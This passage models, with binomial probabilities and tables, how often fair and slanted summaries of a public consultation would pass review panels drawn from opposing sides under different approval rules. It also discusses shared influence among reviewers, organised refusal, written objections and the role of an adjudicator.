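Suppose that a summary is fair and that each reviewer has a 70% chance of approving it. Suppose also that the reviewers decide independently, so that knowing one person's vote would not help to predict another's. Both assumptions are for illustration. If a side has n reviewers and needs m approvals, its chance of accepting the text is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

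where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n. For two approvals out of three, this is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. Both sides have to accept, so the text passes with probability 0.784² = 0.615.

The table also covers a panel where one reviewer always refuses to approve, and a slanted text that each reviewer on one side has an 80% chance of approving and each reviewer on the other side has a 40% chance of approving.

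| Rule | Fair text passes | Fair text passes with one constant refuser | Slanted text passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 on each side | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 on each side | 61% | 38% | 32% |
| 6 of 10 on each side | 72% | 62% | 16% |
| 7 of 10 on each side | 42% | 30% | 5% |
| 12 of 20, counted together | 89% | 82% | 60% |

Requiring unanimity blocks almost every slanted text, but it also blocks seven out of eight fair ones. Pooling all twenty votes passes more fair texts than any other rule, but it also passes most slanted ones, because approvals from one side offset objections from the other. On average, the slanted text gets eight approvals from the side it favours and four from the other, which is exactly the twelve it needs.

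In every column, requiring six of ten reviewers on each side does better than requiring two of three. With more reviewers, the result depends less on chance and more on how widely each side accepts the text. Requiring seven of ten would protect better against slant, but more than half of fair summaries would fail the first vote. A government could accept that if it expected revision to fix most problems.

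These results depend heavily on the 70% figure. Under the six-of-ten rule, a fair text passes 40% of the time if each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving it, and 94% of the time if that chance is 80%. A redraft that won over a few more people on each side could therefore make the text much more likely to pass, which is a good reason to pay for a second session.

Several refusers on the same side would reduce a fair text's chance of passing much more than one would. Under the six-of-ten rule, it passes 47% of the time with two refusers, 28% with three, 10% with four, and never with five.

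### When reviewers influence one another

Real reviewers on the same side would not decide independently, because they read the same news, may belong to the same organisations and would discuss the summary before voting. Suppose that an event before the vote affects everyone on a side, such as a campaign leader praising or attacking the summary. The event is equally likely to raise or lower every member's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and each side's event is independent of the other's. For a fair text, each member's chance of approval becomes either 90% or 50%, so the average is still 70%.

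| Rule | Fair text, independent votes | Fair text, shared influence | Slanted text, independent votes | Slanted text, shared influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 on each side | 12% | 18% | 3% | 7% |
| 2 of 3 on each side | 61% | 54% | 32% | 31% |
| 6 of 10 on each side | 72% | 47% | 16% | 26% |
| 7 of 10 on each side | 42% | 34% | 5% | 13% |
| 12 of 20, counted together | 89% | 77% | 60% | 56% |

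Shared influence removes much of the advantage of a larger panel. Under the six-of-ten rule, fair texts now pass less than half the time, and less often than under two of three. Slanted texts pass more often than before, because reviewers on the side they hurt are sometimes lenient at the same time. If everyone on a side always votes the same way, ten reviewers are no more informative than one. Under every rule that counts the sides separately, the fair text then passes 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and the slanted one 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4).

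Officials could reduce this problem by having reviewers vote privately before discussion, then again after it. They could also draw reviewers from different places and organisations and keep the draft confidential until the second vote. If the two votes differed greatly, officials would know that the discussion had influenced the reviewers, but not whether they had heard a good argument or given in to pressure.

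Ten reviewers per side would still be worth having, because they can read more responses than three can and are more likely to include someone who understands a neglected argument. A reviewer who finds a real omission can help the panel even if everyone on that side then votes the same way.

### Rules against abuse

Random selection is the main protection against organised refusal. If 10% of the opponents who respond belong to a group that wants to block any summary, a random draw of ten opponents has only about a 1% chance of including the four members needed to cut the pass rate to 10%. If the group makes up 30% of those opponents, the chance rises to 35%. Officials would also have to invite replacements at random, since otherwise the people who accept might be mostly activists.

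Anyone who votes no should have to state an objection, naming the passage and the submissions or counts it misrepresents. An opponent of the charge might write that "some respondents raised concerns about cost" is misleading because the theme table shows that 40% did so. A reviewer objecting to an omission would cite the missing submissions and say where their argument belongs. Reviewers could object to the summary's overall emphasis in the same way, for example by pointing out that the opening paragraph covers a theme raised by 4% of respondents while one raised by 30% comes last. The adjudicator would then need to read only the cited evidence, not all 50,000 responses.

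The adjudicator would rule on any objection the two sides could not settle themselves, as Minnesota's board did with challenged ballots. A reviewer could still vote no after losing a ruling, because the vote would mean little if the adjudicator could overturn it. But a reviewer who refused to give any reason could be replaced by a reserve. The adjudicator should decide whether to replace a reviewer, since a ministry could use that power to remove its critics. Two reserves on each side would add £350 to the cost of the first session.

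A limit on objections would keep the adjudicator's work within one day. If each reviewer could submit one, there would be at most 20, leaving about 21 minutes for each in a seven-hour day. Allowing three per reviewer would leave seven minutes for each objection. An individual limit is fairer than a limit for each side, because the majority on a side could use up a shared limit before a member with an unusual concern could object. Reviewers could still send any number of minor corrections to the drafter, and the adjudicator would not have to consider them.

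If the revised text also failed, the adjudicator would settle the sentences still in dispute and publish the reasons along with each side's vote. To discourage either side from holding out, everyone should know in advance that the default for a disputed theme is its count and one sentence from each side. The adjudicator would check these against the submissions. The ministry should not choose the adjudicator alone. It could propose several candidates, let each side strike some, and pick one of the rest by lot.

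How often a fair summary would reach the adjudicator depends mostly on shared influence. Suppose that a redraft raises each reviewer's chance of approval by 10 percentage points and that the second vote is otherwise independent of the first. If reviewers voted independently of one another, fewer than 2% of fair summaries would fail both votes under the six-of-ten rule. If the shared influence from the earlier example lasted through both votes, about 24% would fail both, and the adjudicator would decide their final wording.
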